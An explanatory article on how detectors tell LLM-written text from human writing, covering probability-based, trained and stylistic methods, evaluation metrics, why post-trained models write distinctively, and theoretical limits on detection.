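# Telling LLM-generated text from human writing: why the two can separate cleanly, and what a perfect score shows

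## What does a human-versus-machine detector decide, and how is it scored?

Machine-generated text detection is the task of deciding whether a person or a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) wrote a given text. *Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that got a perfect score at telling human books from machine-written ones. The same method often failed to identify which model had written a machine-written book, especially when it had few or none of that model's books for comparison.

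Unaided readers find it hard to tell even whether a human or a machine wrote a text. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) had 214 people judge 500 texts, half of them by language models, and the answers were right about 59% of the time. Two automated tools reached 88%. The way a language model handles a sentence helps explain why software can do so much better than people, and why it can still misidentify which model wrote a text.

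### Probability, rank, entropy and perplexity

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. To write, it picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection*, Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) list the usual ways to pick a token, which are to always take the most likely one or to draw at random from a shortlist of likely ones. A base model has only been trained to continue text. Post-training, a later round of training, turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions.

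The same calculation works on existing text, and the scoring model can be different from the generator, the model that produced the text. Shetty and colleagues scored every book with the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

Take the sentence "She drank tea from a jar". Suppose that after "She drank tea from a" the scoring model gives "cup" a probability of 0.50, "mug" 0.25, "pot" 0.15 and "jar" 0.10, with nothing left for any other token. (These numbers are invented, and a real model spreads its probability over tens of thousands of tokens.)

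The *rank* of a token is its place in that list, so "jar" has rank 4 and "cup" would have had rank 1.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain the model is before the next token appears. It is calculated as −Σ p log₂ p, which is the sum of each probability times its base-2 logarithm, with the sign changed. Here it is about 1.74 bits. If the model had put all its probability on "cup", the entropy would have been zero. The entropy is the same whether the writer then chooses "cup" or "jar", because it depends only on the model's prediction.

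*Perplexity* measures how surprising the whole text is, on average per token. It is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities, flipping the sign and undoing the logarithm. If the five tokens after "She" had probabilities of 0.05, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.10, the perplexity would be about 6.3, so the tokens were on average as surprising as a blind pick among about six equally likely ones. If the last token were "cup" instead, the perplexity would be 4.6.

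Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) used these quantities in *GLTR*, an early detection aid that coloured each word by its rank in a language model's predictions: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for the rest. Machine text of that period was mostly green and yellow. Students' accuracy at spotting generated text rose from 54% to 72% when they could see the colours.

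### One text, three questions

*Detection* means deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a text. *Attribution* means deciding which model from a list of candidates wrote it. Suppose the text is a chapter of a novel written by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the candidates are GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet. The right answer is "a language model" in detection and "GPT-5.1" in attribution. Mistaking the author for GPT-4.1 is an error in attribution but not in detection, because GPT-4.1 is also a language model.

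If GPT-5.1 is taken off the list, a method that has to name a candidate will name the wrong model, but a method capable of *open-set rejection* can correctly answer "none of these". Huang, Chen and Shu (2024) make the same distinction in *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* between a closed problem, where the true author is always among the candidates, and an open one, where the author may be missing.

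Open-set rejection, in which a method can answer "none of these", can also serve as detection. Shetty and colleagues gave their method reference books by language models only, so the correct result for a human book was to find no close enough match. But "none of these" is a weaker conclusion than "a person wrote this", because a book by a model missing from the list should get the same answer.

### Three families of detector

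Recent comparisons such as *SnapJudge* (2026), which covers mathematical and scientific text, test detectors from three families. Nearly all of these detectors first compute a number, then classify the text by whether that number is above or below a cut-off called the *threshold*.

**Trained classifiers** learn from texts labeled "human" or "machine". Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, built several from BERT and its relatives, older language models that turn a passage into a string of numbers instead of continuing it. They added a final layer with two outputs, one per label, and trained the whole network on tens of thousands of answers by people and chatbots. The network converts its two outputs into probabilities that sum to 1, and the probability of "machine" is the score. BERT takes in at most 512 tokens at a time, so longer texts must be split. Pangram, a commercial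 detector, also splits a text into windows and labels each one. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) classifies a whole book by the share of windows that Pangram does not label human. A share of zero means no AI text, anything above zero and up to 25% means light AI text, and more than 25% means substantial AI text.

**Probability-threshold methods** need no training on labelled examples. The simplest version computes a text's perplexity and calls the text machine-written if the figure is low, because language models tend to produce text to which other language models assign high probability. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) shows that an unusual prompt can mislead this method. Its example is a few sentences GPT-4 wrote when asked about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without the prompt, "capybara" next to "astrophysics"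 is improbable, so the detector computes a high perplexity and labels the passage human-written. Binoculars instead divides the logarithm of the perplexity by the logarithm of the cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions are to another, closely related model on the same text. An odd subject raises both numbers, so the ratio stays fairly steady. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, and Binoculars correctly called it machine-written. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), which applied Binoculars to encyclopedia articles, describes setting the threshold to give a desired rate of false alarms, which requires texts of known origin.

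**Stylistic methods** measure features of the writing. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) uses 14 features, including mean sentence length, the share of punctuation and the variety of the vocabulary. Its classifier, a logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. This method also learns its weights from labelled texts, but a person chooses the features. Across eight language models and five kinds of text, the classifier was right about 92% of the time. One of its most dependable features, entropy, measures how evenly a text uses its different words and does not involve a language model's predictions.

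The families overlap. The best stylistic detector that Baidya and colleagues built includes the perplexity of each sentence among its 60-odd features. Shetty and colleagues take entropies from a language model, as a threshold method might, but then map how the entropy changes from one token to the next and compare this map with maps of books by known models. Such a map is a *fingerprint*, a measurable pattern that recurs across the output of one author or model.

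A newer method, outside the three families, is to ask a strong chatbot. In 2024 this worked badly. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text* that GPT-4o was 55% accurate at judging who wrote the prose, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2, a model from November 2026. In a larger test on about 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon correctly identified 97% of the fully machine-written texts, the same share as Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts.

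Any detector that learns from labelled examples can learn to rely on a *confound*, a difference between the human and machine texts in a dataset that lets a detector tell them apart but is not due to who wrote them. For example, if the machine texts in the training set happen to be longer, the detector can separate the two groups by length alone. Baidya and colleagues guarded against this by pairing each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its word count. Some of the most likely confounds are *surface cues*, features that a program can measure without looking at the words, such as line breaks, spacing or the rate of punctuation.

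### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector gives each of 100 human and 100 machine texts a score between 0 and 1, where higher means more machine-like. The table shows the results of applying two different thresholds to these scores (the numbers are again invented).

| Call it "machine" above | Human texts called human | Human texts called machine | Machine texts called machine | Machine texts called human |
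|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 99 | 1 | 70 | 30 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of human texts that the detector wrongly labels machine-written, and the *miss rate* is the share of machine texts that it wrongly labels human. Moving from the lower threshold to the higher one cuts the false positive rate from 5% to 1% but raises the miss rate from 10% to 30%. The right threshold depends on the use. For a teacher about to accuse a student, the false positive rate matters most. *AEyeDE* (2026) accordingly reports how many machine texts its detector catches when it wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Hans and colleagues use a false positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000, which 100 human texts are far too few to measure.

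*AUC* scores a detector without using a threshold. It is the fraction of all machine-human text pairs in which the machine text has the higher score. There are 10,000 such pairs here, so if the machine text scores higher in 9,700 of them, the AUC is 0.97. Random guessing gives 0.5. An AUC of 1 means every machine text scored higher than every human text, so some threshold would separate the two groups without error.

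A detector may not use that threshold. Baidya and colleagues trained a classifier on answers by people and ChatGPT, then tested it on answers by people and a different model, Mistral-7B. The AUC was 0.876, but only 57% of the verdicts were right, hardly better than chance. Machine texts scored 0.9997 on average and human texts 0.85, so the classifier ranked the texts fairly well but still labelled most human texts as machine-written. Hans and colleagues add that AUC often has little to do with how many machine texts a detector catches when its false positive rate must stay below 1%.

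*Macro-F1*, unlike AUC, depends on the threshold. For each class, F1 combines the fraction of texts given the label that belong to the class with the fraction of texts in the class that were given the label. It equals 2C/(2C + E), where C is the number of texts correctly given the label and E is the number of errors that involve the class. At the 0.5 threshold, F1 is 180/195, or 0.923, for the machine class and 190/205, or 0.927, for the human class. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.925. At the 0.8 threshold it falls to 0.84, although the detector's scores, and therefore the AUC, have not changed. The averaging matters more in attribution, where each candidate model is a separate class and a model with three test books counts as much as one with thirty.

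### When a person drafts and a model edits

All these scores require a correct label for every text in the test. For a text that a person drafted and a model edited, the correct label depends on who compiled the test. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) found no consistent definition of what detectors are supposed to detect. One survey it quotes includes any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which would include a human essay whose grammar a chatbot had corrected. Another refers only to content "generated by LLMs".

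Suppose a student writes an essay and has a chatbot smooth the wording. *D2C-Routing* (2026) labels the source of the content and the source of the expression separately, which gives four combinations. The student's essay is human content in machine wording, but a yes-or-no detector must label it either human or machine. Desai and colleagues make much the same division between ideas and prose. Their benchmarks count a human text as machine prose once it has passed through a language model, however light the edit, and the lightest edits in one benchmark change a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only once the editing passes a certain amount. The same essay can have different correct labels under the two definitions, so Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram on the edited texts.

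Other researchers define the classes differently. Huang and colleagues describe some studies that put all mixed texts in the machine class and others that give them a third class. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) sorts peer reviews into five levels of AI assistance and counts three of those levels as AI-generated.

The choice has a large effect on the error rates. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on application essays from before the release of ChatGPT. GPTZero's false positive rate was very low when only its "AI" verdict counted as an accusation, but it rose by an order of magnitude when "mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts also counted. Shan and colleagues found that their stylistic features separated edited texts from wholly generated ones with an AUC of 0.98,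 but from human ones with an AUC of only 0.80. On those features, an edited text is still much like the human draft it came from, so a test that counts edited texts as machine-written is much harder than one with only human and wholly generated texts.

Some recent work no longer gives a single verdict for a whole text. *MixDetect* (2026) measures AI editing word by word, and *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text* (2026) assigns an author to each token. The books that Shetty and colleagues used raise none of these difficulties, because language models produced the machine books from the outline onwards and the human books came from Project Gutenberg, a free online library of mostly works old enough to be out of copyright.

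## Why does machine writing differ from human writing at all?

Language models learn to write by imitating human text, so if the imitation were perfect, a detector could not tell the two apart. Researchers have proposed four reasons why machine text still differs. Training only approximates human writing. The rule for picking tokens excludes unlikely ones. Post-training rewards one style of writing. And a single model answers millions of requests, whereas human texts come from millions of authors.

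### Training towards likely continuations

In its first stage of training, a model reads human text and adjusts its probabilities so that the tokens people wrote become less surprising. In principle, this does not make its writing bland. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that people finish "She drank tea from a" with "cup" 50% of the time, "mug" 25%, "pot" 15% and "jar" 10%. A model that matches these proportions exactly has an average surprise of 1.74 bits. A model that overrates the favourite, giving the same words 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%, has a higher average surprise of 1.87 bits. Training therefore pushes the model towards the human proportions, including the 10% for "jar".

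Real models miss those proportions. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), small GPT models learned an artificial language with known probabilities, so the researchers could compare the variety of the models' output with that of the language. The output lost some of the language's variety even though the models had no post-training. Researchers call such a loss *mode collapse* because the output gathers around the most common possibilities (the modes).

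Errors also build up as a model writes, because each token it adds becomes part of the text it has to continue. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports the average entropy at each step across 5,000 generated samples per model. Entropy kept rising in the generated texts, while human text stays about equally surprising from beginning to end. For encyclopedia articles and stories, entropy rose about as fast in large models as in small ones. This drift makes machine text less predictable, so it can't explain the unusual predictability of most chatbot text, which is what perplexity-based detectors look for.

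### The rule for picking tokens

One source of the difference is the sampling rule. Models usually draw each token from a shortlist. A common method, *top-p sampling*, keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set share, such as 90%. In the tea example, "cup", "mug" and "pot" add up to exactly 90%, so the model never writes "jar", although people write it one time in ten.

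According to *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026), typical cut-off settings would rule out 8–18% of the tokens that human writers chose. The machine texts were more predictable than the human ones, and simple classifiers relied mainly on this difference. Stricter cut-offs made the machine texts easier to detect. Model size and design also mattered in some analyses, so the cut-off cannot be the only cause.

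The way a model samples tokens does little to explain its style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) compared 16 models at *temperatures* of 0 and 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of token is. At 0 the model always takes the likeliest token, and at 1 it uses its probabilities unchanged. Texts by the same model at the two settings usually had much the same grammar. *Entropy in Large Language Models* (2026), a small study, likewise found that temperature made little difference to the entropy per word of machine text. This entropy was lower than that of a large corpus of American English.

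### Post-training that rewards one manner of writing

In much of post-training, people, or models standing in for them, compare finished answers, and the model learns to produce more of what they prefer. Even a mild preference can have a large effect. Suppose a base model begins half its stories in a familiar way, and raters shown a familiar and an unusual opening side by side pick the familiar one 70% of the time. If the model writes two openings for each prompt and learns to imitate the ones raters pick, the share of familiar openings rises to 60% after one round, 70% after two and 90% after five. Real methods are more complicated but can amplify a preference in a similar way.

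Raters do seem to prefer familiar text. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews one study that found this preference and another that found that variety survives early post-training, when the model imitates example answers, but falls once the model starts learning from preferences. The examples can matter too. A third study in the review traced one open model's habit of writing about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

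The narrowing also shows up in a much simpler task. When asked to pick something at random, post-trained models tend to keep giving the same answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compares these models with base models and attributes the repetition to post-training. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites evidence that the repetition gets worse at every stage of post-training, even though the models can correctly describe the spread of answers they should be giving.

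The largest comparisons of grammar support the same conclusion. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) took 12,000 human texts, including academic papers, news, fiction and television scripts. It gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human author had written next. The comparison used 66 features drawn up by the linguist Douglas Biber, such as average word length, hedging phrases and the passive voice.

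GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as the human authors. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often and the word "camaraderie" 162 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. The post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 showed similar patterns, though with less extreme vocabulary, while the base versions stayed close to human rates. Larger models were no more human in style than smaller ones.

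Reinhart and colleagues describe the style of post-trained models as noun-heavy and dense with information. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) also found that machine-written statistics reports were denser than writing by either students or experts. The students used more first-person pronouns, contractions and words like "well" and "anyway".

Milička and colleagues also had models continue human texts, and scored the results on six broader dimensions that combine many of Biber's features. Most models shifted the texts in the same directions, for example from an involved, conversational style towards an informational one. The base version of Llama 3.1 matched human style most closely. Its continuations differed from the human ones about as much as the second part of a human text differs from the first. Instructions also affected style. With the long instructions that ChatGPT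 used in 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo's style was closer to that of several GPT-4 models than to its own style under a short prompt.

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal grammar of English to compare opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with machine-written versions of them. The newspaper's prose hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. Post-trained models released later were less varied in grammar and word types than the base models of 2023, which had used a wider range of word types than the journalists. But the later models also differed in size and training data and were given explicit instructions, so post-training may not be responsible for the whole decline.

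Post-training can affect the same habit differently in different models. In a very small test, *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found four em dashes in about 8,000 words by the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and none in about 9,000 words by the post-trained version. Other developers' assistants are known for using too many. A tendency towards dense, polished prose may be common, but specific habits depend on how each developer trains its models.

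### One model, many requests

People who write a metaphor about time each draw on a different history, whereas every copy of a model has had the same training. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for such a metaphor 50 times each, and most of the answers compared time to a river. They then gave the models 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar the answers were. They converted each answer to an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and calculated the *cosine similarity* between embeddings, which is 1 when two of them point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both began an advertisement with "Elevate your iPhone with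 our".

These figures are hard to judge without knowing how similar human answers would be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. Any two answers to the same question share a topic and some vocabulary, and even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20–32% had a similarity above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so this overlap accounts for only part of their similarity. The river was also still common, appearing in 80.5% of the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models, followed by a long tail of rarer images.

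Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, made the missing comparison between models and people. They took 390 requests in 13 languages, each of which at least three volunteers had already answered, and collected 50 answers per request from each of 23 models. Two answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, two from different models 0.750, and two from different people 0.657. The models' answers were about four times as long as the volunteers', which could have distorted the result. When the researchers cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap between one model and several people hardly changed, but they did not report the same check for answers from different models. In Basque, unlike the other languages, different people's answers were more alike than different models' answers.

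A model repeats itself, and different models repeat one another to a lesser degree. A detector can therefore learn a great deal about a model from a few thousand samples, and what it learns will apply to the model's next million texts. A sample of a few thousand people represents human writing much less well.

### Fingerprints that run in families

If a model resembles a single, very prolific author, the traditional methods for identifying authors should work on it. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues, 2025) tests them on four public datasets. Outfox contains student essays and machine answers to the same prompts. Deepfake covers ten kinds of text and seven families of models. HC3 and Ghostbuster contain GPT-3.5 Turbo text on a range of subjects.

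The features were simple measures of how often each text used particular runs of two to four words, three to five characters, or two to four parts of speech. For example, "drank tea from" is both a run of three words and an instance of the pattern verb, noun, preposition. A standard classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, learned from at most 5,000 texts per class. Its F1 scores were 0.947 on Deepfake, 0.967 on HC3, 0.980 on Ghostbuster and 0.987 on Outfox, where it beat the best published neural network. Most of the texts were only 300 to 500 words long. GPT-4 was no harder to detect than the older models, with an F1 of 0.98 on a separate dataset.

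McGovern and colleagues found that the fingerprints persisted across different kinds of text. When they trained a classifier on nine of the ten kinds in Deepfake and tested it on the tenth, they found no statistically significant drop in performance. Models within most families also had similar fingerprints. For instance, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA used parts of speech in nearly the same proportions as the 65-billion-parameter version.

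Detectors trained on one model's text worked much less well on models from other families. McGovern and colleagues measured *recall*, the share of machine texts that a detector catches. Recall fell by an average of only 0.01 when they tested a detector on other models from the same family, but by 0.62 on models from other families. With a drop of 0.62, a detector that caught 95 of 100 texts from its own model would catch about 33 of 100 from a model in another family.

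This casts doubt on the idea that detectors recognise machine writing in general. These detectors had learned the habits of one model family, so we shouldn't expect them to flag text without those habits. The differences between individual models also make it possible to identify which model wrote a text. McGovern and colleagues could not establish where the habits come from. One clue is that a chat-trained version of LLaMA had a different fingerprint from the untuned version, although the two have the same architecture.

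### A compact core and a scatter of people

*Human Texts Are Outliers* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) takes nearly the opposite view of machine text, arguing that machine texts form a compact core and that human texts scatter around it, too varied to count as a single class. An ordinary two-class detector learns what its sample of human texts looks like, and may then fail on people who write differently. The paper argues that a detector should instead learn the shape of the machine core and classify everything outside it as human.

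They support the argument with a theorem. Let D measure how poorly the human training texts represent human writing as a whole (the chi-squared divergence between the two), and let q be the share of human texts. Then there is a two-class detector whose excess error is below some small amount Δ on the training data but above 0.9 × q × (D + 1) × Δ in the real world. If half the texts are human and D is 9, the real-world excess is more than 4.5 times Δ. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a detector, so the argument depends on the experiments.

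The main version of the method uses a neural network to turn each text into a point in a space with many dimensions. Training finds the centre of the machine texts and adjusts the network to reduce their average squared distance from it. A new text that lands far from the centre counts as human. On the Deepfake dataset, which has texts by 27 models, this version reached an AUC of 0.983, while a version with an ordinary two-class output reached 0.890. The main version scored 0.979 on kinds of text missing from the training data and 0.934 on texts by models missing from it. DeTeCtive, a strong earlier detector, scored 0.765 and 0.843 in the same two tests.

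A high AUC still left many errors. At a true positive rate of 95%, the false positive rate was 8.9% on the main test and 25.8% on unseen models.

Zeng and colleagues also measured the spread of the two classes using cosine distance, which runs from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions). The average distance was 0.30 between two machine texts, 0.47 between two human texts and 1.60 between a human text and a machine text. Human texts were more spread out, but the distance between the classes was more than three times the distance between human texts. That looks more like two tight groups far apart than a core with a scatter around it. On a second dataset, RAID, which includes machine texts that someone had altered, the averages were 0.19 between two machine texts, 0.87 between two human texts and 0.79 between a human text and a machine text. This fits the claim much better, since human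 texts were further on average from each other than from machine texts.

The network that measured these distances had already gone through *contrastive* training, which pulls some texts together and pushes others apart, so the distances may partly reflect that training. The detector's own training also included a contrastive step with labelled human and machine texts, so it did learn from human examples. The experiments are good evidence that drawing a boundary around machine text works better than dividing two classes, but weaker evidence about the natural shape of human writing.

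Grammar provides better support for that part of the claim. Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, compared six models with *New York Times* journalists. A language model writes like an average journalist in the sense that, according to Gude and colleagues' summary, the journalists differed more from one another than any of them did from a model.

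Zeng and colleagues' success on unseen models is consistent with the failure that McGovern and colleagues found. A detector trained on one family of models learns the features of that family's text, while one trained on two dozen models can learn features they share, some of which will probably also appear in a new model's text. This does not explain what those shared features are.

### A trait of all machine text, or an assistant's style?

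Detectors may pick up something present in all machine text, because every model approximates human writing and most use a sampling rule that drops unlikely tokens. They may instead pick up the style of post-trained assistants. Base models can be used to test these explanations, since they produce machine text but haven't been trained to be assistants.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They took the openings of five kinds of human text (scientific abstracts, fiction, opinion pieces, college essays and news) and compared three continuations of each: the original, one by a base model, and one by the post-trained version of the same model. They kept only machine continuations within 20% of the original's length and filtered out incoherent base-model texts.

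They first measured how much of each continuation also appears in a large collection of public text from before 2023. For each word, they found the longest run of words starting there that appears in the collection, then averaged the lengths. For the four words "drank tea from a", the lengths are 4, 3, 2 and 1 if the whole phrase appears in the collection, and the average is 2.5. If only "drank tea" and "from a" appear, the lengths are 2, 1, 2 and 1, and the average is 1.5. In all five kinds of text, the human continuations scored highest, followed by those from base models and then those from post-trained models. We can conclude little from the higher human scores where the collection contains the same sources as the test, but that overlap cannot explain why base models scored higher than their post-trained versions.

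Anand and colleagues then tested the texts with commercial detectors. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts as machine-written and GPTZero flagged 84.5%, but each flagged fewer than one in ten of the base models' texts.

Part of the gap could have come from the prompts, which differed between the two versions because post-trained models are designed for a chat format. To test this, Anand and colleagues gave both versions of three models the same plain text to continue. Post-training still raised the detection rate, by 30.8 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, 50.7 for Llama-3.1-8B and 89.9 for Gemma-2-9B. The prompt format therefore explains some of the difference, but far from all. The comparison cannot identify which part of post-training is responsible.

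This is strong evidence that today's leading commercial detectors depend mainly on the style that post-training produces. Base-model text clearly differs from human text too, but a detector trained mostly on assistants' writing could miss those differences. Reinhart and colleagues trained classifiers on base-model text specifically. A simple one, which adds up the features separately, was about 75% accurate on Llama's base models, where guessing would give 50%. One that also used combinations of features did better. Both were more accurate on post-trained models.

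Those traces may differ from model to model. Reinhart and colleagues also tested their classifiers on scientific abstracts by people and by GPT-3.5, whose text was not in their training data. Abstracts were an unfamiliar kind of text, which lowered every classifier's accuracy, but the classifiers trained on text from post-trained models still did better than chance. Those trained on text from base models were right 50% of the time, no better than chance.

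It also helps to explain the failure across families that McGovern and colleagues found. Their Deepfake dataset includes base models such as GPT-J and the original LLaMA, alongside models with various kinds of post-training. Most of these models were never trained to write like a modern chat assistant, so a detector had less of a common style to pick up. Most plausibly, both explanations are partly right. Machine text in general differs from human text in fairly weak ways that may vary from model to model, and post-training adds a stronger style that many current assistants share.

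### What each explanation predicts

If detectors rely on a trait of all machine text, a detector trained on current models should work on future ones, whatever their developers do in post-training. The trait should fade only as models come closer to the true proportions of human writing, or as sampling rules change. Researchers disagree about how fast that could happen. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* gives little reason to expect that larger models alone will stop errors from building up. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* gives more reason for optimism about variety, since its theory predicts that a model's variety will approach the human level as its predictions approach the best possible ones, and that further training on human data can bring this about.

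If detectors rely on the assistant style, their success depends on choices that developers can change. Even a very capable new model would be easy to detect if it wrote in a familiar style, but existing detectors could all miss a model with a different style until they were retrained.

Such a change may have already begun. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether language models could tell students' group-chat messages from current models' imitations of them. Most of the post-trained judges treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of a machine, which matches the style Reinhart and colleagues had described two years earlier. In these chats, however, those features were more typical of the students, while the machine messages relied more on verbs and had a more varied vocabulary. The evidence is correlational and comes from one kind of text, but it suggests that the signs of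 machine writing can reverse from one generation of models to the next.

Retraining should restore a detector's accuracy as long as each model keeps its own narrow style, because one model will still be writing for millions of people. Under the assistant-style explanation, detectors should have serious trouble only if developers start to reward variety itself, so that a model's answers to different users differ as much as the users do.

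## How does more text turn a small difference into a clean split?

A single word is weak evidence of whether a person or a model wrote a text, even when the two use that word at different rates. But a long text contains thousands of words, and a detector can add up the evidence from all of them. Researchers have worked out how well the best possible detector could do, using assumptions that are only partly true of real writing.

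### Overlap limits every detector

*Total variation distance*, or TV, measures how different two sources of text are. It is the largest gap between the probabilities the two sources give the same event. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

In the earlier tea example, people finish the sentence with "cup" 50% of the time, while the model that overuses the word does so 70% of the time. No other gap is larger, so TV is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. Suppose a detector given only the final word labels "cup" as machine-written and everything else as human. Its false positive rate is 50% and its miss rate is 30%. These add up to 0.80, which is 1 − TV, and no other rule gives a smaller sum.

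The share of machine texts that a detector catches can therefore exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, averaged this limit over all false positive rates to get a limit on AUC:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

The AUC can be at most 0.5 + TV − TV²/2. A TV of 0.20 therefore limits the AUC to 0.68, and an AUC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least about 0.55. Catching 90% of machine texts while flagging only 1% of human ones requires a TV of at least 0.89.

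Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that if more advanced models imitate people more closely, TV will shrink, and even the best possible detector will do little better than guessing. They estimated the TV between web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, and found that it fell as the models grew. Because the true TV is extremely hard to estimate, as they acknowledge, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. This hides most of the differences between two texts, so the estimate could fall even if the true TV did not. GPT-2 is also a base model, and post-training tends to move a model's style away from human writing. Reinhart and colleagues found that larger models were no more human in style than smaller ones.

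### Longer samples overlap less

TV also depends on how much text the detector sees. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) argues against the pessimists that several samples from one source are easier to classify than one. If the samples are independent, the TV between collections approaches 1 exponentially as the number of samples grows.

Their proof works by counting. Suppose a detector is given 200 independent endings to the tea sentence, all from the same source. People would write "cup" about 100 times and the model about 140 times, so the detector labels the collection machine-written if "cup" appears more than 120 times. By chance, about 0.2% of human collections would exceed that threshold and about 0.1% of machine collections would not. With 200 endings, the 20-point difference that was nearly useless for a single word separates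 the two sources almost perfectly.

The number of samples a detector needs grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample. If a better model halves that distance, the detector needs four times as many. Closer imitation therefore means that detection takes more samples, but it becomes impossible only if the imitation is exact. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, sees no contradiction between the two results, since one is about bringing the sources closer together and the other is about collecting more evidence.

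The best possible detector is the *likelihood-ratio detector*. It calculates the probability of the whole text under each source and picks the source with the higher probability. In the tea example, each "cup" multiplies the ratio of machine to human probability by 0.70/0.50, or 1.4, while each "mug" multiplies it by 0.15/0.25, or 0.6. Over a long text, these modest factors can multiply into a very large or very small ratio. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that this detector's false positive rate and miss rate add up to 1 − TV, the lowest total possible.

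The likelihood-ratio detector's AUC can still be lower than the formula's upper limit. For a single word in the tea example, it is 0.60, not 0.68. But its AUC is never below 1/2 + TV/2, so it approaches 1 as TV does. In practice, nobody can build this detector for ordinary prose, because it needs the probability that a person would write any given text.

### Many weak clues, and a ceiling

Suppose a detector scores each token, and machine tokens score 0.1 standard deviations higher on average than human ones. (The standard deviation measures how widely the scores scatter around their average.) This difference is so small that a randomly chosen machine token outscores a randomly chosen human token only 53% of the time.

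The detector then averages the scores over the whole text. If the tokens are independent, averaging over n tokens divides the standard deviation by √n and leaves the gap between the classes unchanged. At 100 tokens the standard deviation is a tenth of its original size, so the gap, which was 0.1 standard deviations for single tokens, is one standard deviation for text averages. With n tokens, the gap is d = 0.1 × √n standard deviations. For bell-shaped scores, AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

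So far the only scatter has come from the tokens, but texts also differ because one person habitually writes more predictably than another, and a model's output varies with its prompt. Suppose each text has its own underlying average, and these averages have a standard deviation of 0.05 in both classes. Then d becomes 0.1/√(1/n + 0.05²), and the table shows the effect.

| Tokens in the text | AUC if authors do not differ | AUC if authors differ |
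|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

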